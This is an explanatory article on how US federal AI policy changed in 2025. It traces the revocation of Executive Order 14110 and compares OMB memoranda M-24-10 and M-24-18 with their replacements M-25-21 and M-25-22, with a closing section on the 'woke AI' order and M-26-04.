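# From Executive Order 14110 to Executive Order 14179: how US federal AI rules changed in 2025

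## Biden's AI order and its revocation in January 2025

The United States has no general federal law on artificial intelligence. Federal agencies get most of their rules on using and buying AI from the White House. The president signs an executive order (EO), a directive to the executive branch that a later president can revoke. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, then writes memoranda that bind the agencies but give the public no right to sue. President Biden signed EO 14110 in October 2023, and OMB followed it with memoranda M-24-10, on agencies' use of AI, and M-24-18, on their purchases of it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On 3 April, OMB replaced the two memoranda with M-25-21 and M-25-22.

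The replacement came about ten weeks after the revocation and had different effects. Much of Biden's order covered matters other than agencies' use of AI, and many of the agencies' duties did not depend on the order.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covered topics from drug development to robocalls. The order included over 100 requirements for agencies, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of federal AI duties by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office. Section 4.2 of the order contained the main demands on AI developers.

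In Executive Order 14110, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president steer industry for national defence. He directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), and how it protected the training and the weights. It also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and capacity.

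Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, reporting requirements depended on computing power. They covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. They also covered computing clusters in a single data centre with fast networking and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that capacity would take about eleven and a half days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. Section 4.2 required companies to give the government information, but not to wait for approval before training or releasing a model.

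The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards body inside Commerce, had 270 days to write guidance for developers. This was to include a generative AI companion to NIST's existing AI Risk Management Framework, a second companion on secure software development, and guidelines for red-teaming. NIST was also to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, focusing on cybersecurity and biosecurity. These were guidelines, but companies had to report the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance once it existed.

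The important part for agencies was section 10. It gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance and specified much of its content. Each agency would appoint a Chief AI Officer (CAIO) to promote AI use and oversee its risks. OMB would set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, drawing on a list in the order that included public consultation, checks for discrimination, notice to the people affected and human review of adverse decisions. OMB would also name uses that agencies must presume to be risky. It issued the guidance, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, the 150th day. Section 10 allowed another 180 days to bring AI contracts into line with the guidance, and OMB issued M-24-18 on 24 September.

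Section 10 of the order also encouraged federal agencies to adopt AI. Biden discouraged agencies from broadly banning generative AI, and he told the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, to prioritize chatbots and coding tools for cloud security approval.

OMB could bind agencies without Biden's order. Some commenters on the draft of M-24-10 asked for consequences for agencies that failed to comply, such as conditions on their budget approvals. In its reply to public comments, OMB (2024) pointed to federal information law, which covers binding government-wide policies on information technology. The final memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, cited two Acts of Congress alongside EO 14110. The citations to those Acts became important when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

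### Two orders in four days

Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025, in section 2(ggg) of the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Many accounts wrongly credit the revocation to EO 14179, which he signed three days later. EO 14110 was one item in a long list of revocations, on subjects from climate policy to the order of succession at the Agriculture Department. Trump later put the total at 78 Biden orders and memoranda, in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. In EO 14148's statement of purpose, he attacks diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation but does not mention AI. In section 3(b), he put the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council in charge of reviewing everything agencies had done under the listed orders.

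The editors of the U.S. Code and GAO both attribute the revocation of EO 14110 to EO 14148. The revocation is easy to misattribute to EO 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), because Trump wrote in its first section that "This order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". No later clause of that order revokes anything by name. Section 5, headed "Implementation of Order Revocation", refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110" because EO 14110 had already been revoked.

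EO 14179 set up the follow-through:

- Trump's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser were to review at once all actions under EO 14110. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".
- The same three officials had 180 days to submit an AI action plan. The White House published it in July 2025.
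- OMB had 60 days to revise M-24-10 and M-24-18 "as necessary" to fit the new policy.

OMB missed the last deadline, 24 March, by ten days. The Biden memoranda therefore remained in force until 3 April, 70 days after EO 14179, and agencies running risky AI systems still had to follow the old safeguards. Where an agency could not change a rule immediately, EO 14179 called for "all available exemptions" in the meantime. M-24-10 already let agencies waive safeguards in writing, so an agency could in principle have relaxed them before OMB revised the memorandum.

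### What changed outside the memoranda

Neither order required the White House to publish the results of its review, so the effects have to be traced case by case.

The clearest loss was the reporting duty for developers. Commerce had begun collecting information from companies in early 2024, and that September its export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed making the arrangement permanent. Its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required developers above the thresholds to report every quarter. The law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* identified EO 14110 and the Defense Production Act as the proposal's two main legal bases. Commerce had not finalised the rule when Trump took office. Revoking EO 14110 removed the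 instruction to collect such reports, but Commerce could still require them under the Defense Production Act.

Biden's order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models. This provision had a firmer basis because it built on EO 13984, which Trump had signed on 19 January 2021 and which EO 14148 did not revoke.

The AI Safety Institute survived the revocation, with changes. Commerce had created it inside NIST in November 2023 to test advanced models, and in August 2024 the institute signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept the voluntary agreements and the testing of models for cyber and biological risks, and gave it the added job of opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.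 NIST's AI risk framework also stayed in place, although the July 2025 action plan recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

### Duties that did not depend on Biden's order

The revocation had less immediate effect on federal agencies, because Congress and Trump had both imposed AI duties on them before Biden issued his order. The notes to the U.S. Code section titled *Responsibility of Director* contain the texts of two statutes and Trump's EO 13960 of December 2020, all of which were still in force in 2025.

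| Source | Duty | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Government Act of 2020, section 104 | OMB issues guidance on agencies' use of AI and updates it every two years; agencies publish plans to comply | Updates run until April 2037, by GAO's count |
| Advancing American AI Act (2022), section 7225 | OMB makes agencies keep inventories of their AI uses and publish them where practicable | February 2028 |
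| Advancing American AI Act, section 7224(d) | OMB maintains a means of ensuring that AI contracts follow its guidance and address privacy and civil rights | 23 December 2027 |
| EO 13960 (2020) | Agencies prepare an inventory every year and follow nine principles for AI use | No end date, but a president can revoke it |

The 2022 Act's inventory duty began 60 days after enactment and runs for five years, so it ends in February 2028. EO 13960 would still require an annual inventory after that. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) relies on the Act, EO 13960 and M-25-21 together for the 2025 inventory. Both the Act's inventory duty and EO 13960 exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

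So OMB had to replace M-24-10 if it cancelled it, but the replacement could be much weaker. Under the AI in Government Act, OMB must "identify best practices" for finding and reducing discriminatory effects and must recommend ways to remove barriers to AI while protecting civil liberties. The Act does not require agencies to test a system before using it, offer anyone human review, or stop using a system that fails. Biden and OMB had chosen to add those requirements. Similarly, the 2022 Act calls for a list of AI uses, while Biden told OMB to expand reporting on how agencies manage the risks of each use. EO 13960 goes further on paper because it directs agencies to fix or retire AI that violates its principles, but those principles are broad, such as "understandable" and "accountable".

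Congress had also provided no penalty for delay. The 2020 Act gave OMB 270 days to issue the guidance, a deadline that passed in September 2021. GAO found in December 2023 that OMB still had not issued it. OMB did so only in March 2024, five months after Biden's order set a new deadline. That history suggests the statute alone would not have produced much.

### Reactions to the revocation

The revocation was expected because Republicans had promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal the order. They called it a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and said it imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. These two complaints are not equally well founded.

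The complaint about innovation had support in Congress and in parts of industry. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, called the order an "AI Red Tape Wishlist" in October 2023. Senator Ted Cruz and former senator Phil Gramm argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2024 that the internet had grown under light regulation and AI should too. The same month, Representative Nancy Mace chaired a House hearing on "White House Overreach on AI", where the main objection was that the Defense Production Act, a statute for wartime supply, gives the government no authority to supervise software. Defenders could answer that the order asked only the largest developers for reports and that Commerce had drafted its rule as an addition to its existing surveys of the industrial base. No court settled the question. "Red tape" seems to overstate what companies had to do in January 2025, but the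 worry about where a permanent reporting system might lead was more reasonable.

The complaint about ideology concerned the equity language in Biden's order and its instruction to assess "disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination". In EO 14179 Trump called for AI free of "engineered social agendas". But the AI in Government Act, which he signed in December 2020, also directs OMB to address discriminatory impact and bias. Since the law already required OMB guidance on discrimination, the disagreement was over how much agencies should have to do about it.

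Civil rights groups had wanted stronger rules than Biden's. *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Agency Use* (2024), a digest of civil society comments by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, lists requests to cover AI in the immigration system and public housing, and to let the public propose other uses to be treated as risky. A year later, these groups were defending the rules they had considered too weak. The American Civil Liberties Union warned in February 2025 that Trump was dismantling protections against AI that makes unfair decisions about people's jobs, housing and benefits. Alondra Nelson, who had led Biden's science office, said the 60-day deadline would show whose rights and safety the new administration considered worth protecting. The administration could reply that it had ordered OMB to revise the memoranda, not abolish them.

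Some Democratic legislators had seen the weakness of relying on an executive order. In June 2024 Senator Gary Peters of Michigan and a Republican, Senator Thom Tillis, introduced the PREPARED for AI Act to write risk safeguards for agencies into statute. The bill did not pass before that Congress ended, so a new president could still revoke the protections.

The large AI companies did not ask the Trump administration to scrap all of Biden's AI policy. When the White House invited comments on its action plan in early 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and in exchange offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government, perhaps through a reworked AI Safety Institute. Anthropic asked the administration to keep the institute and expand the government's capacity to test models for national security risks. Their support was partly self-interested, because both companies already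 had testing agreements with the institute and developers find it easier to deal with one federal body than with fifty state legislatures.

Voluntary testing does not address the objection that AI safety groups pressed hardest. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, used its submission to call for mandatory off-switches and a moratorium on systems that people could not control. EO 14110 contained no measures that strong, but it required developers to tell the government about very large training runs that were planned or under way. A company can decline to do that under a voluntary agreement.

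## How the rules on agencies' use of AI changed in April 2025

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), issued by Trump's budget director Russell Vought, replaced M-24-10 but kept its framework. Agencies must still identify their risky AI uses, apply minimum practices to them, and stop using AI that does not comply. The definition of AI did not change. Both memoranda leave national security systems to other rules and exempt the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices.

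The new text is about a third shorter than the old one, at 9,700 words against 14,700, according to *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025). Friedler contributed to M-24-10 as a White House official, so she is not a neutral observer, but she and Selbst acknowledge that some of the cuts may have only tidied the text. Other cuts removed duties that mattered to the people whose cases AI helps to decide.

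### Which uses count as risky

In M-24-10, OMB set up two categories of AI. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on a particular person's or organisation's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. AI was "safety-impacting" if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Rights-impacting uses had to meet extra requirements, mostly on discrimination and individual redress.

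Vought merged the two earlier categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, into "high-impact AI", whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights, services, safety, infrastructure or strategic assets. The new definition omits the environment but is otherwise largely similar. Neither memorandum defines "principal basis", so agencies had to interpret it themselves.

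The list of uses that agencies must presume to be risky changed more. Under M-24-10, the presumption applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. Under M-25-21, it applies only to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action. A tool can significantly influence a decision without being a main basis for it. Agencies previously had to presume such a tool was risky unless they could justify treating it otherwise, but the presumption may no longer apply to it.

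The list itself also became shorter. These uses disappeared:

- protecting elections and voting infrastructure
- detecting emotions, thoughts, impairment or deception
- copying a person's likeness or voice without consent
- school and university uses, such as influencing admissions, detecting cheating and monitoring students
- decisions on child protection, custody and adoption, and on protecting elderly or disabled people
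- controlling industrial emissions and managing industrial waste
- monitoring prisons, predicting who will become a victim of crime, and forecasting migration
- tenant screening, home valuation, credit scoring and choosing whom to audit
- workplace surveillance and tracking workers' time on task

The rules still cover many of the most sensitive uses, including medical diagnosis, facial recognition and crime forecasting by law enforcement, decisions on federal benefits and loans, access to public housing, hiring and firing of federal employees, and limits on protected speech. Axios (2025) reported that they also still cover immigration and asylum.

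A use not on the list can still be high-impact if it meets the definition, which expressly covers access to education, housing and credit. But no one has to explain in writing why an unlisted use falls outside the definition. In a March 2025 letter to Vought, the ACLU (2025) and twelve other groups gave eight examples of uses covered by M-24-10 that affect fundamental rights. Four are no longer on the list: emotion detection, copying a person's likeness, surveillance of schoolchildren, and child welfare decisions.

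### Who can exempt a use

A determination is a written finding that a listed use does not meet the definition. Under M-24-10, only the CAIO could make one. The CAIO had to base it on a risk assessment of that system in its context and report it to OMB, with evidence, within 30 days. The agency then had to certify every year that the determination was still valid.

M-25-21 allows an "appropriate agency official" to make the determination and notify the CAIO in writing. It does not require a risk assessment or yearly certification. The CAIO must keep a central record of these determinations and can reverse them at any time. The agency must still publish a summary of each one with its reasons.

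M-25-21 is inconsistent about what OMB receives. Under section 4(a), CAIOs provide determinations to OMB "upon request", but the table of actions at the end requires agencies to report them directly to OMB every year and 30 days after significant modifications. The table cites section 4(a)(iii) for this requirement, but that section covers only waivers. An agency following the main text could therefore make many determinations that OMB would not see unless it asked for them or read the published summaries.

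It is also unclear when an official has to write a determination. The duty applies to uses "in these categories". If the categories include only AI that is already a principal basis for a decision, an official who thinks a tool falls short of that test doesn't have to write one. An agency could also read the duty as covering any AI in a listed field, which would create a written record for borderline tools.

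The rules on waivers changed very little. A waiver lets an agency skip a minimum practice for a use that meets the definition. Under both memoranda, the agency's Chief AI Officer (CAIO) may grant one if the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or "would create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The CAIO cannot delegate the decision and must report it to OMB within 30 days. Agencies must certify waivers yearly and publish a summary of each.

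### What agencies must do

| Subject | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test in conditions as close as possible to real use | Test and plan for risks, reflecting expected real-world outcomes |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, benefits, risks and data quality | Similar topics, plus costs, a reassessment schedule and signed acceptance of risk |
| Independent review | CAIO, oversight board or an office with testing duties | Any reviewer in the agency who took no part in development |
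| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review and new tests at least yearly | Ongoing, with "periodic" human review where feasible |
| Staff training and human oversight | Required | Required |
| Human review or appeal | Rights-impacting uses, where practicable | All high-impact uses, when appropriate |
| Public consultation | Consult affected communities on rights-impacting uses | Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate |
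| Disparities between demographic groups | Test rights-impacting AI for them and reduce harmful ones | No separate test; monitor for possible breaches of civil rights law |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Required for rights-impacting uses | No duty |
| Opt-out in favour of a human | Rights-impacting uses, where practicable | No duty outside pilots |
| Plain-language public notice | Required | No duty, though inventories continue |
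| Benefits that do not outweigh risks | Agency should not use the AI | No such rule, but agencies must stop if proper mitigation is impossible |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt on conditions |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Both memoranda require impact assessments to include evidence of the AI's expected benefit and of the quality of its data. M-24-10 went further on risk by requiring agencies to document who would be most affected and how the system might fail, and to show that AI was better suited to the task than alternative strategies. Under M-25-21, agencies compare the AI with "existing agency processes" and must assess possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Friedler and Selbst could not tell whether Vought meant the shorter wording to lower the standard. Agencies had already had the longer version for a year, so they may have needed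 less explanation.

The cost analysis and the signature of an official who accepts the risk are both new requirements. The signature makes it harder for an agency to claim that nobody approved a harmful system. However, Vought encourages agencies to choose signing officials who are responsible for the success of the programme using the AI, and these officials have a reason to want the AI running. The official must receive the independent reviewer's comments before signing, but the reviewer cannot block the system.

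M-24-10 required the independent evaluation to ensure that the AI's expected benefits outweighed its potential risks. M-25-21 does not give the reviewer this task. M-24-10 also said that agencies "should not use the AI" if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks, but this was a recommendation.

Because a model can be accurate overall but much less accurate for one group, M-24-10 required agencies to test rights-impacting AI for significant differences in performance between demographic groups. Agencies had to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias", and stop using the AI for decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.

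M-25-21 still requires agencies to record data on protected classes where relevant, to describe planned measures against harms such as unlawful discrimination, and to monitor for effects that may break civil rights law. It does not require agencies to compare groups, and an agency that never does so may not notice these effects.

Friedler and Selbst see this as a deliberate narrowing, because the text no longer uses the words "equity" and "bias", and the discrimination it still addresses is already illegal. They add that Trump rejected the legal theory of disparate impact in EO 14281, later in April 2025. Under that theory, a practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification can be unlawful even if nobody intended that effect. Algorithmic discrimination is often unintended, so the order weakens the remaining duty in practice.

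M-25-21 omits the two practices in M-24-10 that gave individuals some control before or just after a decision. Under M-24-10, agencies had to tell people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits, and give them a way to contact the agency. They also had to let people opt out of AI in favor of a human alternative where practicable. The opt-out had large exceptions. It did not apply to AI used solely against fraud, cyberattacks or crime, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive it for "undue hardship".

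M-25-21 also requires agencies to publish less about their AI use. M-24-10 required a plain-language explanation of each risky system in the inventory and yearly totals for uses that agencies keep out of the public inventory, including the Defense Department's. M-25-21 requires neither.

M-24-10 required human review only for rights-impacting AI, while M-25-21 requires it for all high-impact uses, so someone harmed by AI that affects safety may now be able to appeal. But M-25-21 requires review only "when appropriate", which leaves agencies room to refuse, as "where practicable" did in M-24-10.

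Vought's memo exempts a pilot from the minimum practices if it is of "limited scale and duration" and the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks it. When possible, people must be given notice and be able to opt in and out, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. The memo sets no maximum number of people or months. OMB's earlier memo had encouraged pilots as a last stage of testing, with safeguards in place, but had limited its testing exclusion to controlled conditions. The exemption is reasonable in that an agency cannot learn how a tool performs in real use without trying it, but a pilot can deny someone a benefit just as a full programme can.

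Agencies had to comply with M-24-10 by December 2024, unless OMB granted an extension of up to a year. M-25-21 gave them 365 days from 3 April 2025 to document the new practices. The new deadline was four months later than the longest extension allowed under M-24-10.

### One benefit claim under both memoranda

If an agency uses a model to score disability benefit applications and staff deny every application that scores below a cut-off, the score is a principal basis for the denial. Benefit decisions are on both lists, so the minimum practices apply under either memorandum unless the CAIO grants a waiver.

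Under M-24-10, the agency would compare the model's error rates across demographic groups before using it, and seek the views of affected communities. It would tell applicants about the AI and, where practicable, let them choose a human assessor. If an applicant was denied because of a low score, the agency would tell her that AI had led to the denial and how to appeal. It would review and retest the model at least once a year.

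Under M-25-21, the agency would still have to test the model, assess its impact, obtain an independent review and train its staff. The applicant could still seek human review. But the agency would not have to compare error rates between groups, offer a human assessor at the start, or tell her it had used a model. Constitutional due process generally entitles people to notice when the government takes away a benefit, but that notice might not mention AI. If she does not know about the score, she can dispute the result but will struggle to challenge the model. A reviewer who checked the original medical evidence might find the mistake anyway.

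Now suppose that a low score only sends the file to a caseworker, who reads it and decides. The score may significantly influence the result, because the caseworker knows the model flagged the file. Under M-24-10, the agency would have to presume the model was rights-impacting, and only the CAIO could find otherwise. Under M-25-21, an official could conclude that the caseworker's reading, not the score, is the principal basis for the decision. The agency could then skip all the minimum practices, including human review on appeal, though other law might provide an appeal.

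### How people received the new memorandum

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) claimed that the new memoranda "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction" from the previous administration. It described CAIOs as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". The texts of the memoranda only partly support these claims. CAIOs were already expected to advocate for AI's benefits and remove barriers to its use under M-24-10, and they must still oversee compliance with the risk rules under M-25-21. In a White House press release, Lynne Parker of the White House science office welcomed the removal of "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". Parker had also worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, and Friedler and Selbst suggest that continuity of staff partly explains the continuity of the rules.

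*New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), from the think tank Brookings, argued, contrary to the White House, that the memos largely continued earlier policy. It pointed out that Vought had kept the chief AI officers, their council, the agency governance boards, the inventories and most of the risk practices, so agencies' earlier investments would keep their value. Brookings was right about the institutions but wrong to present public disclosure of waivers as new, since M-24-10 had already required it. It also gave the compliance deadline as 15 April 2026 instead of 3 April.

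In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Clara Langevin (2026) of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, put more weight on the requirements that were dropped, including opt-outs, public notice and active checks for discrimination. She argued that the looser rules would produce uneven protection because small agencies lack the staff to design their own safeguards. Her comparison is mostly sound, but she called the new waiver standard "broader" and "more permissive" when its wording did not change. She also wrote that remedies had narrowed from human review to appeals, although M-25-21 requires both when appropriate.

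Langevin's case is stronger than Brookings' for people affected by agencies' decisions. Although most of the old system would still be in place for an agency official, someone claiming benefits would have fewer ways to learn about the AI or avoid it.

Republicans in Congress supported the president's direction. At a House hearing on AI in government in June 2025, committee chairman James Comer argued that AI could make government "smaller, less costly" (*Statement for the Record*, 2025). Representative Nancy Mace stressed savings and better services (House Oversight Committee, *Mace Opens Hearing Examining the Federal Government’s Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Those aims do not require weaker safeguards, and Biden's memorandum also promoted AI adoption. If Congress had passed the 2024 bill from Senators Peters, a Democrat, and Tillis, a Republican, Vought could not have removed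 its safeguards by memorandum.

The industry response was friendly but cautious. In Washington Technology's *Industry awaits how OMB AI guidance on paper will be implemented* (2025), Gordon Bitko of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, urged officials to draw on companies' expertise in streamlining adoption. Manoj Saxena of the Responsible AI Institute, which promotes AI governance, welcomed the continuity but called the omission of copying people's likenesses, a use M-24-10 had listed, "a missed opportunity".

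In *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind*, Mariah Wildgen of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, objected that the April 2025 guidance omitted "critical language around explicit civil rights enforcement and transparency". Wildgen is right that it dropped the notices and discrimination tests, but agencies must still assess effects on civil rights.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Washington Technology that the guidance kept the core requirements "on paper". He doubted that agencies would follow it faithfully, citing reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, was using AI in ways that could expose sensitive data. His doubt applies to both memoranda, because each tells agencies to stop using AI that does not comply but relies largely on the agencies to judge whether it does.

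## How the rules on buying AI changed

When an agency buys AI instead of building it, the vendor holds much of the information that the agency needs for an impact assessment. Memorandum M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), by Biden's budget director, Shalanda Young, set out how agencies should obtain that information and what else to put in their contracts. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), replaced it on 3 April 2025.

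Neither memorandum binds vendors directly, because OMB can give orders to agencies but not to their suppliers. Young wrote in a footnote that M-24-18 "does not create rights or obligations for contractors or the public". A vendor takes on a duty by signing a contract that contains it. If an agency forgets to ask for test results, the vendor does not have to provide them, even if OMB told the agency to ask. Adding a term to an existing contract generally requires the vendor's agreement, so the agency's best chance to add one is when it decides whether to renew.

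### A purchase under M-25-22

The agency first assembles a team from offices such as purchasing, cybersecurity, privacy and civil rights. The team lists the risks and, as far as practicable, judges whether the agency is likely to put the system to a high-impact use. This is hard for a general chatbot, because staff may find new uses for it after the purchase. M-24-18 told agencies in that position to decide at the planning stage whether the winning bidder would have to support risky uses. M-25-22 only asks them to identify "reasonably foreseeable" ones.

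The judgment is harder because the two memos word the test for high-impact AI differently. M-25-21 refers to "a principal basis" for a decision, but a footnote in M-25-22 gives the phrase as "the primary basis". A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis. If a caseworker gives equal weight to a score and a medical report, the score is a principal basis but arguably not the primary one. The footnote cites M-25-21 for the term's meaning, so M-25-21's wording should prevail. But a purchasing officer who reads only M-25-22 might leave the safeguards out of the contract.

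In the solicitation, or call for bids, the agency must disclose any planned or likely high-impact use when practicable. It must also tell bidders what documentation it will need, which should be enough to complete the impact assessment. M-24-18 had similar rules, but it also listed eight kinds of information that agencies had to consider requiring, including performance for different demographic groups, the origin of the training data, and known limitations. The new rules omit this list, so an inexperienced agency has less help deciding what to ask for.

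When bids arrive, the agency must test the offered systems "to the greatest extent practicable". This duty is broader than the one in M-24-18, whose main text required agencies to compare competing products only when buying general-purpose generative AI.

The contract must provide for the minimum practices for high-impact uses and let the agency monitor the system regularly, for instance every quarter. Agencies must evaluate the system on data they have chosen themselves. The vendor should not have access to that data, since it could use it to tune the system to pass the tests. The agency may let the vendor do the testing instead, but it must supervise closely and, if feasible, get results detailed enough for someone else to verify. Other terms protect the agency from becoming dependent on one vendor, for example by letting it move its data and models to a competitor.

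The testing terms in M-25-22 are nearly identical to those in M-24-18, but M-24-18 applied them only to rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, while M-25-22 applies them to AI contracts in general, "where applicable". M-24-18 also barred contracts from stopping agencies from disclosing test results. M-25-22 protects only internal disclosure, so an agency could sign a contract that keeps a poor result from the public.

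### What Vought added and removed

| Subject | M-24-18 | M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| American-made AI | No preference | Maximize its use |
| Training commercial models on agency data | Best practice to prohibit it without consent | Agency procedures should prohibit it for non-public data |
| Moving data and models to another vendor | Required where relevant and practicable | Required where applicable |
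| Tests for discrimination | Vendor supplies results, where appropriate | No specific term |
| Serious AI incidents | Vendor reports them, normally within 72 hours, where practicable | No specific term |
| New AI features | Agencies should require notice in advance | Agencies should consider requiring notice |
| Biometrics | Terms on accuracy, lawful data and outside testing | OMB promises a "playbook" |
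| General-purpose generative AI | Labelling, content filters and red-team results | OMB promises a "playbook" |
| Environmental impact | Agencies should consider it | No specific term |
| Existing contracts for risky AI | Comply by 1 December 2024 | Comply on renewal |

The rules on generative AI were the firmest of the lost safeguards. They covered chatbots and similar tools bought for general use across an agency. Contracts for these tools had to require vendors to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, to try to filter known child sexual abuse material out of their training data, and to document how they trained and tested the model, including red-teaming results.

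The biometric terms recommended that agencies check that a system worked accurately across different groups and that its developer had not trained it on unlawfully collected data. They also recommended that vendors submit facial recognition systems to NIST for testing where practicable. M-25-21 still requires testing before any high-impact use, so an agency cannot rely on a vendor's accuracy figures alone, but the contract does not have to provide for NIST's tests. The environmental terms were even weaker, and suggested that agencies ask about energy and water use when buying general-purpose generative AI.

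The training ban in M-25-22 largely carries over from earlier memos. It says contracts should "permanently prohibit" vendors from using non-public agency data, or the system's outputs, to train commercial models without explicit consent. Young had used almost the same sentence in M-24-18, and M-24-10 had recommended something close to it six months earlier. Vought made the ban somewhat firmer by moving it from a list of best practices into the procedures that agencies' contracts must follow. He also limited it to non-public data, which seems reasonable, since anyone can already use what the government has published.

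The preference for American-made AI is new. Agencies must "maximize" their use of AI "developed and produced in the United States", within the law, but M-25-22 sets no quota and does not explain how to classify a product made partly abroad. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), defined American AI systems in the same words and referred readers back to M-25-22, so it did not settle the question.

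Vought kept two exclusions from M-24-18. One is for common commercial products with AI inside them, such as a word processor that suggests text. The product must be widely available to the public and have substantial functions other than AI, so a word processor that people use mainly for its AI is probably covered by the rules. The other exclusion is for AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally when the contract doesn't require it, such as a chatbot that a consultant uses to draft a report. Agencies must still consider whether to make bidders disclose such use.

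M-25-22 applies to solicitations issued from 30 September 2025, 180 days after 3 April, and to renewals and extensions after that date. M-24-18 had used the same 180-day rule for most contracts. The general terms of M-24-18 began to apply on 23 March 2025, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition*. Vought rescinded them eleven days later. Solicitations issued in the following six months seem to have fallen under neither memorandum, though M-25-22 applies to the resulting contracts when they are renewed.

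In the White House press release on the new memoranda, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow AI adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". This may well be true of federal purchasing in general, but M-24-18's terms for new solicitations can have contributed little to the slow adoption because they had applied for less than two weeks.

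### The order against "woke AI"

M-25-22 is mostly about performance, cost and control of data. Trump added demands about what models say in EO 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which he signed on 23 July 2025. The order tells agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking:** an LLM must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
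- **Ideological neutrality:** an LLM must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

Contracts must require compliance with both. If a vendor breaches the contract and does not fix the breach within a reasonable time, the agency can terminate the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning the model.

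Trump's complaint had some factual basis. He cited a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images, which is inaccurate whatever one's politics. But DEI is the only "dogma" the order names, and Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quoted him condemning "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". A vendor could reasonably wonder whether officials would look as hard for bias in the other direction.

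Vought (2025) turned the order into instructions in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), issued on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the deadline. He restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every LLM vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document on the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. For some uses, an agency may want more information, such as the instructions that steer the model's answers, the results of bias tests, or any changes the developer made to comply with state or foreign regulation.

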